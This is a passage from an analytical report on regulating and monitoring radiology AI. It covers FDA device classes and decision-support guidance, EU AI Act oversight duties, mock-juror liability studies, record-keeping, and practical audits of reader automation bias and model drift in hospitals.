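The special controls for assistive software require manufacturers to break down results by factors such as lesion type and imaging equipment, and to warn about situations in which the device may fail. They do not require manufacturers to report readers' results separately for cases where the device was right and cases where it was wrong. A device can therefore meet all the requirements with a good average result, even if its errors cause readers to miss disease they would have found alone.

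Manufacturers that ran a fully crossed study, in which every reader interprets every case with and without the device, already have the data to check whether its errors mislead readers. Suppose 15 readers interpret 240 cases, and the device misses disease in 12 of them. The study then contains 180 readings of those 12 cases with the device and 180 without it. A hospital could ask the manufacturer for both detection rates, and for the false-positive rates with and without the device on healthy patients it wrongly marked. Twelve cases are too few for a precise estimate, but a large fall in detection would be visible.

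### Triage-only use

Triage software (892.2080) notifies clinicians that a scan may need urgent attention. It may not mark a location on the original image, and it "does not remove cases from a reading queue". The ordinary standard of care remains the default for every scan. Two designs described earlier, safety-net alerts with an outlined region and deferral, therefore need a different class.

The manufacturer's evidence covers how well triage works, such as how soon a clinician opens a flagged scan, and how accurate the AI is on its own. The manufacturer does not have to show that radiologists interpret scans more accurately, or that they remain as careful with unflagged scans.

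A wrong triage result can do harm even if every reader follows the label. If ten flagged scans move ahead of an unflagged one, and each takes six minutes to read, the patient with the unflagged scan waits an extra hour. Radiologists may also learn to treat the lack of a notification as a sign that a scan is normal. Keeping marks off the image does not prevent this, because radiologists can still see from the worklist that the scan was not flagged.

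### Autonomous retinal screening

Software for retinal screening belongs to another class (886.1100), in which the FDA has cleared EyeArt (FDA, 2020) and a version of IDx-DR (FDA, 2021). The manufacturer must report the AI's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, with confidence intervals, and test how its results vary with the camera and the person using it (eCFR). It must also provide training in taking good images and test whether that training works. The regulation does not require a study of assisted readers.

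The label must warn users that the result is only a screening diagnosis and that it is critical to advise the patient to get follow-up care. It must also warn them not to screen for diseases outside the intended use.

An autonomous system's own accuracy results show the effect of AI errors more directly than the average performance of assisted readers does. If the system misses 10% of diseased eyes, the screening result is wrong for those eyes. But knowing that an assistive system misses 10% of cancers isn't enough to work out how many its readers will miss.

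### FDA's refusal to rely on radiologists

In October 2025, the AI company Harrison.ai asked FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. The request covered triage software and all three assistive classes. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, FDA published the petition in December and received more than 45 comments, most of which opposed it. FDA refused the request on 1 April 2026.

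The petition argued that radiologists could readily detect changes in a device that affected safety, by looking at the images or through routine testing. FDA disagreed because a wrong output may lead to a misdiagnosis before anyone knows the patient's true condition. In screening mammography, a physician often can't tell a true-positive output from a false-positive one without a biopsy. The experiments described earlier also cast doubt on the petition's claim, because many readers accepted errors that were visible on the image.

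FDA also refused to treat an earlier clearance as proof that a manufacturer could develop other devices safely. It reviewed several years of clearances for one type of CAD and found that it had put every submission on hold at some point, partly because of deficiencies in the performance tests or their results. Many of the manufacturers already had an authorised CAD device. FDA suggested that manufacturers use predetermined change control plans, which let it review planned modifications in advance.

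Review before sale can't show how readers behave once they are used to a device. When FDA (2020) reclassified detection software, one commenter asked the agency to require data from devices already in use, but the special controls for that class don't require such data.

### Tools that work from text

Many of the language-model tools in the previous section may not need FDA clearance at all. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

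1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. It had not asked for public comment on the 6 January revision, which was unusual for changes of this size, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026).

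The guidance has no separate category for language models. In its examples, the classification depends on what the software analyses and what the clinician does with the result. In one example, software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may show a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable. In another, software drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings, including a specific diagnostic recommendation, for a professional to review and finalise. If the software also analyses the image to produce the findings, it remains a device under FDA's oversight.

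In both examples, FDA says it will not enforce the device requirements when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under its 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one recommendation, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The old rule may have offered little protection. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis more often when it headed a list than when it was shown alone, though the comparison involved few cases.

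FDA discusses automation bias under the fourth condition. It describes errors in which users follow incorrect advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. It considers the risk greater in urgent situations, so software for time-critical decisions remains a device. For example, FDA would not enforce device requirements for some software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk, but would enforce them if the software predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

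Cooley objects that the FDA cites only a 2004 aeronautics paper to support its concern about automation bias. Newer medical evidence partly supports the concern. In the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure made errors from automation bias larger but not more frequent.

For the fourth condition, FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the developer built and tested the software, and a display of missing or unexpected patient data. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* advises developers who use language models to consider whether clinicians will have enough access to the training data to review a recommendation independently. A clinician who reads a model's reasons may still be misled. In the chest imaging study described earlier, better-written reasons made readers more likely to accept a wrong suggestion.

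FDA's recommendations for meeting this condition do not include asking clinicians to record their own diagnosis first. Some developers may need to test the software with users, but a product that meets all four conditions needs no FDA review. A hospital that buys such a product may therefore have to test for itself what happens when the advice is wrong.

### The European rules

In the European Union, manufacturers must certify diagnostic software under the Medical Devices Regulation or a related regulation for laboratory diagnostics. High-risk medical AI will also have to comply with the AI Act. Legislators agreed on 7 May 2026 to keep medical devices under the Act's high-risk rules, although the industry body MedTech Europe (2026) had wanted a single route through the device regulations.

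The agreement postponed those rules for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing. It also gave the European Commission power to limit specific requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that manufacturers will be able to show that they comply with the Act through their existing device certification.

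Article 14 of the Act, which covers human oversight, names automation bias. Providers must design and supply high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, and can disregard or override it. The article does not prescribe a reading order, so a manufacturer might try to comply with a read-first screen, or with a training course and a warning in the manual.

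Those options are unlikely to work equally well. In the trials by Qazi and colleagues, training did not protect physicians from flawed advice, so awareness of automation bias evidently isn't enough to prevent it. The standards that will help manufacturers interpret the Act are not yet in place, and they could require evidence that a safeguard works in addition to a statement that it exists.

Article 26 of the Act also requires hospitals to use high-risk systems according to the instructions, and to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The duty to follow instructions gives a labelled reading order more force than manufacturer's advice would have.

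### When practice departs from the label

If a department shows the marks of a second-read product from the start, the reader no longer completes an unaided search, so the manufacturer's study doesn't show how well the product will work when used this way. Suppose the software leaves 20 of 100 cancers unmarked. At the rates in the Nottingham study, readers would find about 14 of those 20 unaided, but only 8 with AI output in view. Showing the marks only after an unaided search would prevent these six additional misses, provided that readers search as carefully as they would without AI and do not drop findings because the software left them unmarked.

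Clinicians may switch to concurrent reading because it can be faster, and the switch may go unnoticed because the final report looks the same. In both the German screening study and the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, some users departed from the planned workflow even though researchers were studying them. Departures could be more common in a busy department where no one is watching.

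FDA, the manufacturer and the hospital can each help enforce the requirement that clinicians judge a scan before seeing the AI's marks. FDA can act against a manufacturer that promotes an uncleared use, but it generally does not supervise how a physician reads an individual scan. The manufacturer can make the software hide the marks until the reader saves a first judgement. The hospital can check that the image viewer preserves this setting, because a separate viewer may display the results earlier.

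Accreditation bodies could also inspect the workflow. In its comments on the Harrison.ai petition, the American College of Radiology (ACR) suggested that accreditation could add safeguards beyond oversight of the manufacturer or device. A court can consider the label only after a patient is harmed, and it would need records to establish what the radiologist saw first.

### How mock jurors judge disagreement with AI

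Michael Bernstein, who led the chest radiograph experiment in which some AI results were kept and others deleted, has also studied how potential jurors judge radiologists. In a 2025 experiment, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the percentage who held the radiologist liable, as reported by AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI.

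| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in each version of a case. Participants evidently took the AI's correct result as a sign that the radiologist should have found the disease.

In the study described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), participants were less likely to blame a radiologist who missed a brain bleed if they were told how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had found the bleed, the share who blamed the radiologist fell from 72.9% to 48.8% if participants were told that half of the AI's positive results were false. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share fell from half to one-third if they were told how often its negative results were wrong.

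A false-positive share of 50% is modest for screening. In the German study, 62% of the women recalled after a safety-net alert were not diagnosed with cancer after further tests, even though readers had already rejected more than half of the alerts. A juror who knows only that the AI flagged the patient with cancer would not realise how many similar alerts radiologists have good reason to reject.

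### Reading once or twice

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and his colleagues then tested whether the reading order affects blame. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient whose CT scan showed a brain bleed. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible brain damage.

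AJMC (2026) describes two versions of a case in which a radiologist used AI. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then with the AI result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when they read the scan once, compared with 53% when they read it twice. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

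In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes reading twice as a trade-off because it takes longer but reduces liability when the radiologist misses something. The extra time may be small if the second look is brief. Radiologists in the veterinary experiment were no slower when they read the images before seeing the AI result, but they often paid little attention to that result afterwards. Such a brief second look might satisfy a juror but not help the patient.

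These experiments measured the opinions of individuals who read a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another. The radiologist in the second experiment was wrong from the start, so the results do not show how jurors would judge a radiologist who found the bleed and then dropped the finding because the AI had marked the scan as normal.

Other research suggests that jurors favour physicians who follow AI advice, even when it is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* reports an experiment in which a physician had to choose a dose of chemotherapy. Participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the AI's recommendation, including when the treatment harmed the patient. The effect was particularly strong when the AI had recommended standard care.

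Together, these results could encourage radiologists to follow up flags they believe are false, as two readers in the aneurysm study said they would. An unnecessary scan usually carries less legal risk than a missed bleed. Reading the scan before seeing the AI output may reduce the blame for rejecting a flag, but it does not remove this incentive.

### What to keep on record

If a hospital stores only the AI result and the final report, its records may show that the radiologist disagreed with a correct flag, but not that they examined the scan independently. This may be the worst combination of evidence for a radiologist who missed a flagged finding. A saved first reading could show that the radiologist looked at the scan twice, if the record also includes when they finished that reading and when they saw the AI result.

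A stored first reading can also count against the radiologist. In the Milan study, readers often gave up a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. In such a case, the record would show a patient's lawyer that the radiologist originally had the right answer. Nobody has tested how jurors would react, but they might find abandoning a correct reading harder to excuse than being wrong from the start.

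Deleting AI results would avoid some of these disclosures, and in the 2023 experiment it made radiologists slightly more willing to reject false flags. But it would also remove evidence that the AI had misled the reader or had also missed the disease. Deleting a result after a patient makes a claim could cause legal trouble. Before the device goes into use, a hospital therefore needs a retention policy that its lawyers have approved and that applies to every case regardless of outcome.

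A useful record would contain the first reading, the AI result as the reader saw it, the software version and threshold, the final reading, and the time of each step. When the reader rejects a flag, a short reason such as "vessel loop, unchanged since the previous scan" would let an expert witness judge the decision against the images. The hospital should also keep records of alerts that radiologists correctly rejected, because it needs them to calculate the false-positive rate, and mock jurors were more lenient when told such a rate.

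## Checking that the safeguard works in daily use

The records a hospital keeps in case of a lawsuit can also show whether its workflow still operates as planned. Readers find shortcuts, and software updates change the AI's scores, but the final reports may look the same.

Researchers have measured how often radiologists override deployed AI, but there seem to be no published figures on how often readers follow a read-first rule, so a department has to measure this itself. It can count changed answers within a month, but may need years to learn about missed disease.

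### How the designs decay

A read-first workflow turns into concurrent reading when readers enter a token judgement, such as "normal", to unlock the AI result and only then look at the case properly. Extra steps encourage this shortcut. In AuntMinnieEurope's *The five-year experiment*, Benoît Rizk of the 3R Swiss Imaging Network compares a single added step to a grain of sand in a machine.

Token entries also make the AI look more useful than it is. If 100 of 2,000 patients have a disease and the AI finds 90 of them, a reader who always enters "normal" and then accepts the AI's findings will appear to have made 90 mistakes that the AI corrected.

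Readers can also see the AI output before they record their first judgement, for example in a second image viewer. That judgement then already reflects the AI result, so the log contains few disagreements and hardly any changed answers. A department could mistake this for a sign that both the readers and the AI are doing well.

Safety-net alerts lose their value if readers dismiss them by habit, a problem called alert fatigue that usually follows many false alerts. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used an AI tool to detect brain haemorrhage. Fewer than one in five thought false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 said that reviewing them took more time than the tool was worth. They were much more willing to trust the AI when it agreed with them, even though they need it more when it disagrees.

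A high dismissal rate can have causes other than alert fatigue. Readers in the German screening study rejected just over half of their alerts, but many of those alerts may have been false. Readers can also reject correct marks because the disease is hard to see. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, an older reader study, six readers dismissed 32 of 192 correct marks, 25 of them on faint nodules.

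### Overrides in a deployed system

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in one hospital system before and after the system introduced an AI for pulmonary embolism. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second. When the AI found no embolism, they disagreed in 2–3% of cases throughout.

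The fall in rejected flags from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists had learned how reliable the flags were, or that they had stopped checking them carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which. Radiologists were accepting 18 more of every 100 flags than before, and an independent review of accepted flags from each year could show how many of those 18 were real emboli.

Mouse movements were a poor measure of attention. The typical radiologist hovered over the AI's preview image in 32% of notifications. The groups that hovered most often (45% of notifications) and least often (8%) each agreed with about 81% of the flags, while a group in between (26%) agreed with 91%. The researchers suggest that the most active group was looking for reasons to reject a flag and the least active group was bypassing the alerts.

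The hospital's triage software was designed to move flagged scans to the top of the queue, but time stamps showed that for the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was already open. The software therefore hardly ever affected which scans radiologists read first.

A log should also record whether the reader opened the AI output. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, radiologists could consult a fracture-detection AI if they wished. They found 90.0% of 567 fractures, while the AI alone found 93.5%. The AI detected 57 fractures that they missed, but these figures don't show whether the radiologists rejected its marks or never looked at them.

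### Thresholds after an update

A software update can change what a score means even if the department keeps the same threshold. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a commercial mammography AI on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. But it also gave a 10 to 963 examinations that had led to a false-positive recall, up from 774.

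The number of interval cancers scoring 10 barely changed, from 90 of 200 in the old version to 89 in the new one, even though 23 cancers had risen to a score of 10 and 24 had dropped below it. A department therefore has to compare the versions case by case. For this purpose, *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (Bani, 2026), a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends keeping a small local "challenge set" and rerunning it after every major change.

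The images can change as well. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that settings differed across 498 British mammography systems and that software versions changed over time. It did not measure the effect on AI.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a silent trial at two London screening services, where thresholds based on data from 2016 proved far too sensitive in 2023. The AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers noticed within about two weeks and changed the thresholds, which lowered the AI's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%.

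They could act so quickly because a recall rate is available before anyone has a diagnosis. Slower changes are harder to notice, because the rates varied a lot from week to week. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can help by adding up small deviations until they become conspicuous. If *x* is this month's flag rate, μ the expected rate and *k* an allowance for ordinary variation, then

new total = max(0, old total + *x* − μ − *k*)

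If the expected rate is 10% and the allowance is 1 percentage point, a steady rate of 12% adds 1 point a month to the running total and would trigger an alarm set at 4 points after four months. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study at several sites, used this method on AI output and found only a few episodes of drift, so the alarms would not have overwhelmed the staff.

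### What to log

To see how the AI affects decisions, a department can use the log it keeps for legal reasons, which records both judgements, the AI result and the software version. The log should also show when the reader opened the case, when the AI result first became visible in any viewer, how long the reader then spent on the case, and why they changed an answer. Rizk recalls a report that gave "the AI said so" as its justification, which a reviewer would want to follow up.

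Two more steps turn the log into an audit:

1. Someone other than the reader later adds the diagnosis from biopsies, further scans and patient records.
2. Each month, the department counts the changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and separates missed disease from false alarms.

Radiologists may worry that the log will be used against them. Carey (2026) reports in *ECR* that some had this worry at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology. Radiologist Hugh Harvey told the meeting that trends matter more than single cases. If everyone keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI probably has a problem, and if only one radiologist does, the problem may be with that radiologist. But that radiologist could also be the only one still checking the AI's output, so the department needs the diagnoses before drawing conclusions.

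### One month of data

Suppose a clinic's readers assess 2,000 cases in a month, marking each as normal or abnormal before seeing the AI result. They disagree with the AI in 100 cases and switch to its answer in 40 of them. Later diagnoses show that 28 of the switches were right and 12 were wrong.

The AI result therefore led to 16 more correct answers, a gain of 0.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 28 answers, so the gain is probably real but could be very small. The AI result may also have caused harm that the overall gain doesn't show. The table shows two ways the same totals could arise.

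| Result of the switch | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Disease found | 18 | 8 |
| False alarm dropped | 10 | 20 |
| **Right switches** | **28** | **28** |
| False alarm added | 7 | 2 |
| Disease dropped | 5 | 10 |
| **Wrong switches** | **12** | **12** |

The switches led clinic A to find 13 more patients with disease and clinic B to find two fewer. The main benefit for clinic B was fewer false alarms, which may not justify two more missed diagnoses.

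In the 60 disagreements where the reader didn't switch, they may have resisted wrong advice or rejected correct advice. The clinic can't judge its readers without knowing how often each happened.

| | AI right in 12 of the 60 | AI right in 42 of the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers followed the AI when it was right | 28 of 40 (70%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |
| Readers followed the AI when it was wrong | 12 of 60 (20%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |

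In the first column, readers are good at telling right advice from wrong, while in the second they would have done as well by choosing 40 of the 100 disagreements at random. Either result is possible. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a reader study in Singapore, the AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents. The clinic could ask an expert to review all 60 cases without telling them which answer came from the AI.

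Waiting for patients to return is a poor way to check whether a rejected AI flag was correct. In the embolism study, some patients had a second scan within 30 days after a radiologist had rejected an AI flag. The published percentages suggest that this group had only 26 patients. In eight of them, both the radiologist and the AI reported an embolism on the second scan. The radiologist may have missed these clots on the first scan, or they may have formed later.

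The reader and the AI will both be wrong in some of the 1,900 cases in which they agreed. If that happened in just 1% of them, there would be 19 such errors, more than the 12 wrong switches. Studies often leave these errors out. In the fracture study, the AI made 68 errors and the radiologists made 76, which add up to exactly the 144 cases in which they disagreed. The study therefore counted no shared errors, probably because it treated agreement as proof of a correct answer.

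*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* had the same limitation, although it had more chances to catch a missed haemorrhage. Two radiologists and three AI programs all called 3,517 of 3,902 head scans negative, and only the other 385 were reviewed further. Both radiologists missed eight haemorrhages that at least one program detected, but the study can't show how many all five missed.

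The clinic could have an expert review a random sample of its agreements. If the expert found no errors in 200 cases, the true error rate would probably be below 1.5%, since the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. That would still allow up to 28 errors among the 1,900.

With concurrent reading, the clinic would see only the 60 remaining disagreements, and the 12 cases where readers abandoned a correct answer would look like ordinary agreement with the AI.

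### Why missed disease surfaces late

Further tests usually reveal a false alarm within weeks, but a missed disease comes to light only when symptoms develop or the next examination finds it. Larsen and colleagues counted interval cancers for up to 24 months after screening, and the earlier retrospective study of the London AI followed women for 39 months.

An early audit can therefore favour the more dangerous clinic. At the end of the month, the 10 patients whose disease clinic B wrongly dismissed look the same as its 20 correctly dismissed false alarms, so clinic B would report 38 right switches and 2 wrong ones, while clinic A would report 33 and 7.

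Rare AI errors create a second problem, because a department needs many cases to see how readers respond to them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in detection from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cancers needed under each workflow is about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a fall as large as the one in the Nottingham study, from 71% to 39%, requires about 34 cancers that the AI left unmarked under each workflow. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI misses one cancer in ten, reaching that number takes about 57,000 examinations per workflow, or more than two years at 2,000 a month. Detecting a fall from 71% to 60% would take about 480,000 examinations per workflow.

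Switches give an earlier warning. Detecting a drop in the share of correct switches from 70% to 50% would take about 90 switches before the change and 90 after it, or a little over two months for each group in the invented clinic. The department would still have to wait for the diagnoses of patients it had sent home.

### Known-answer test cases

A department can collect evidence on rare AI errors faster by mixing old cases with confirmed diagnoses into the daily worklist. These cases should include real AI errors. If the software records the reader's judgement before showing the AI result, the department can see whether the reader was right at first and whether the AI result changed the answer. If the department adds ten cancers that the AI missed each month, it would reach 34 in under four months.

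Airport security uses a similar method, called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of prohibited items into X-rays of passengers' bags. It measures screeners' performance at work and gives them regular feedback. But *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that some inserted images had visible flaws or showed threats in implausible places. Screeners who recognise a test may behave differently.

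For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 14 radiologists at a large US academic hospital read disguised test cases during their daily work. Researchers took 100 mammograms, half of them positive, and replaced the identifying details in the image files with fictitious names and dates of birth. A department using this method would also have to make sure that no test result triggered a letter or an appointment.

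Test cases can also change the behaviour they measure. A screening unit that reads 2,000 mammograms a month sees about 12 cancers, so adding ten would nearly double the number. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that people, most of them students, detected more simulated cancers when extra targets were inserted. But when the targets were hard to distinguish, people also raised more false alarms, so they had become more willing to report cancer without getting better at recognising it. Adding one or two cancers a month would distort the work less but take years to reach 34, so a screening unit may do better with separate test sessions.

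### Departments that monitor their AI

Many departments do little monitoring. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, 10 of the 16 radiologists were not monitoring their AI, often because it was still in early testing. A common method among the participants was to compare AI results with radiology reports by hand. This finds disagreements but misses every case in which the reader adopted the AI's result.

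Some organisations use parts of the procedure described here:

- The Mayo Clinic has released 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019 and has recently increased its monitoring of them, according to Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*.
- In Moscow, *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* collected 8,406 responses from 33 users, who disagreed with the AI in 20.8% of them. The developers and testers also repeated their calibration tests as the software changed.
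- The 3R network runs new tools silently, then tries them at one site before a wider release. It removes tools whose performance drops, and is developing a procedure for disagreements between radiologists and AI.

### When to change the design

The table suggests how a department could respond to common warning signs. Researchers have not tested these responses as fixed rules.

| Warning sign | Response |
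|---|---|
| The AI's flag rate jumps after an update or on one scanner | Rerun the challenge set and adjust the threshold |
| Readers dismiss most alerts within seconds, and a review finds disease among them | Show fewer, more reliable alerts, and check that the higher threshold doesn't hide too much disease |
| First judgements take a few seconds or are nearly always "normal" | Simplify the form, and treat the results as concurrent reading until the entries improve |
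| Readers drop more disease because of the AI than they find | Hide "normal" results, or show the AI only as a check after the reading |
| Readers rarely switch, even when the AI is right | Try concurrent reading on comparable cases |
| First judgements become less accurate over the months | Schedule regular periods of reading without AI |

A department should withdraw the tool if the harm continues after such a change, or if nobody can establish which software version produced a result. It can suspend the tool sooner, without waiting for statistical significance, if readers are abandoning findings of serious disease. Someone must have the authority to withdraw or suspend it. Carey reports that the consultant Sergey Morozov, speaking at the radiology congress, recommended a governance committee with the power to decommission AI systems.
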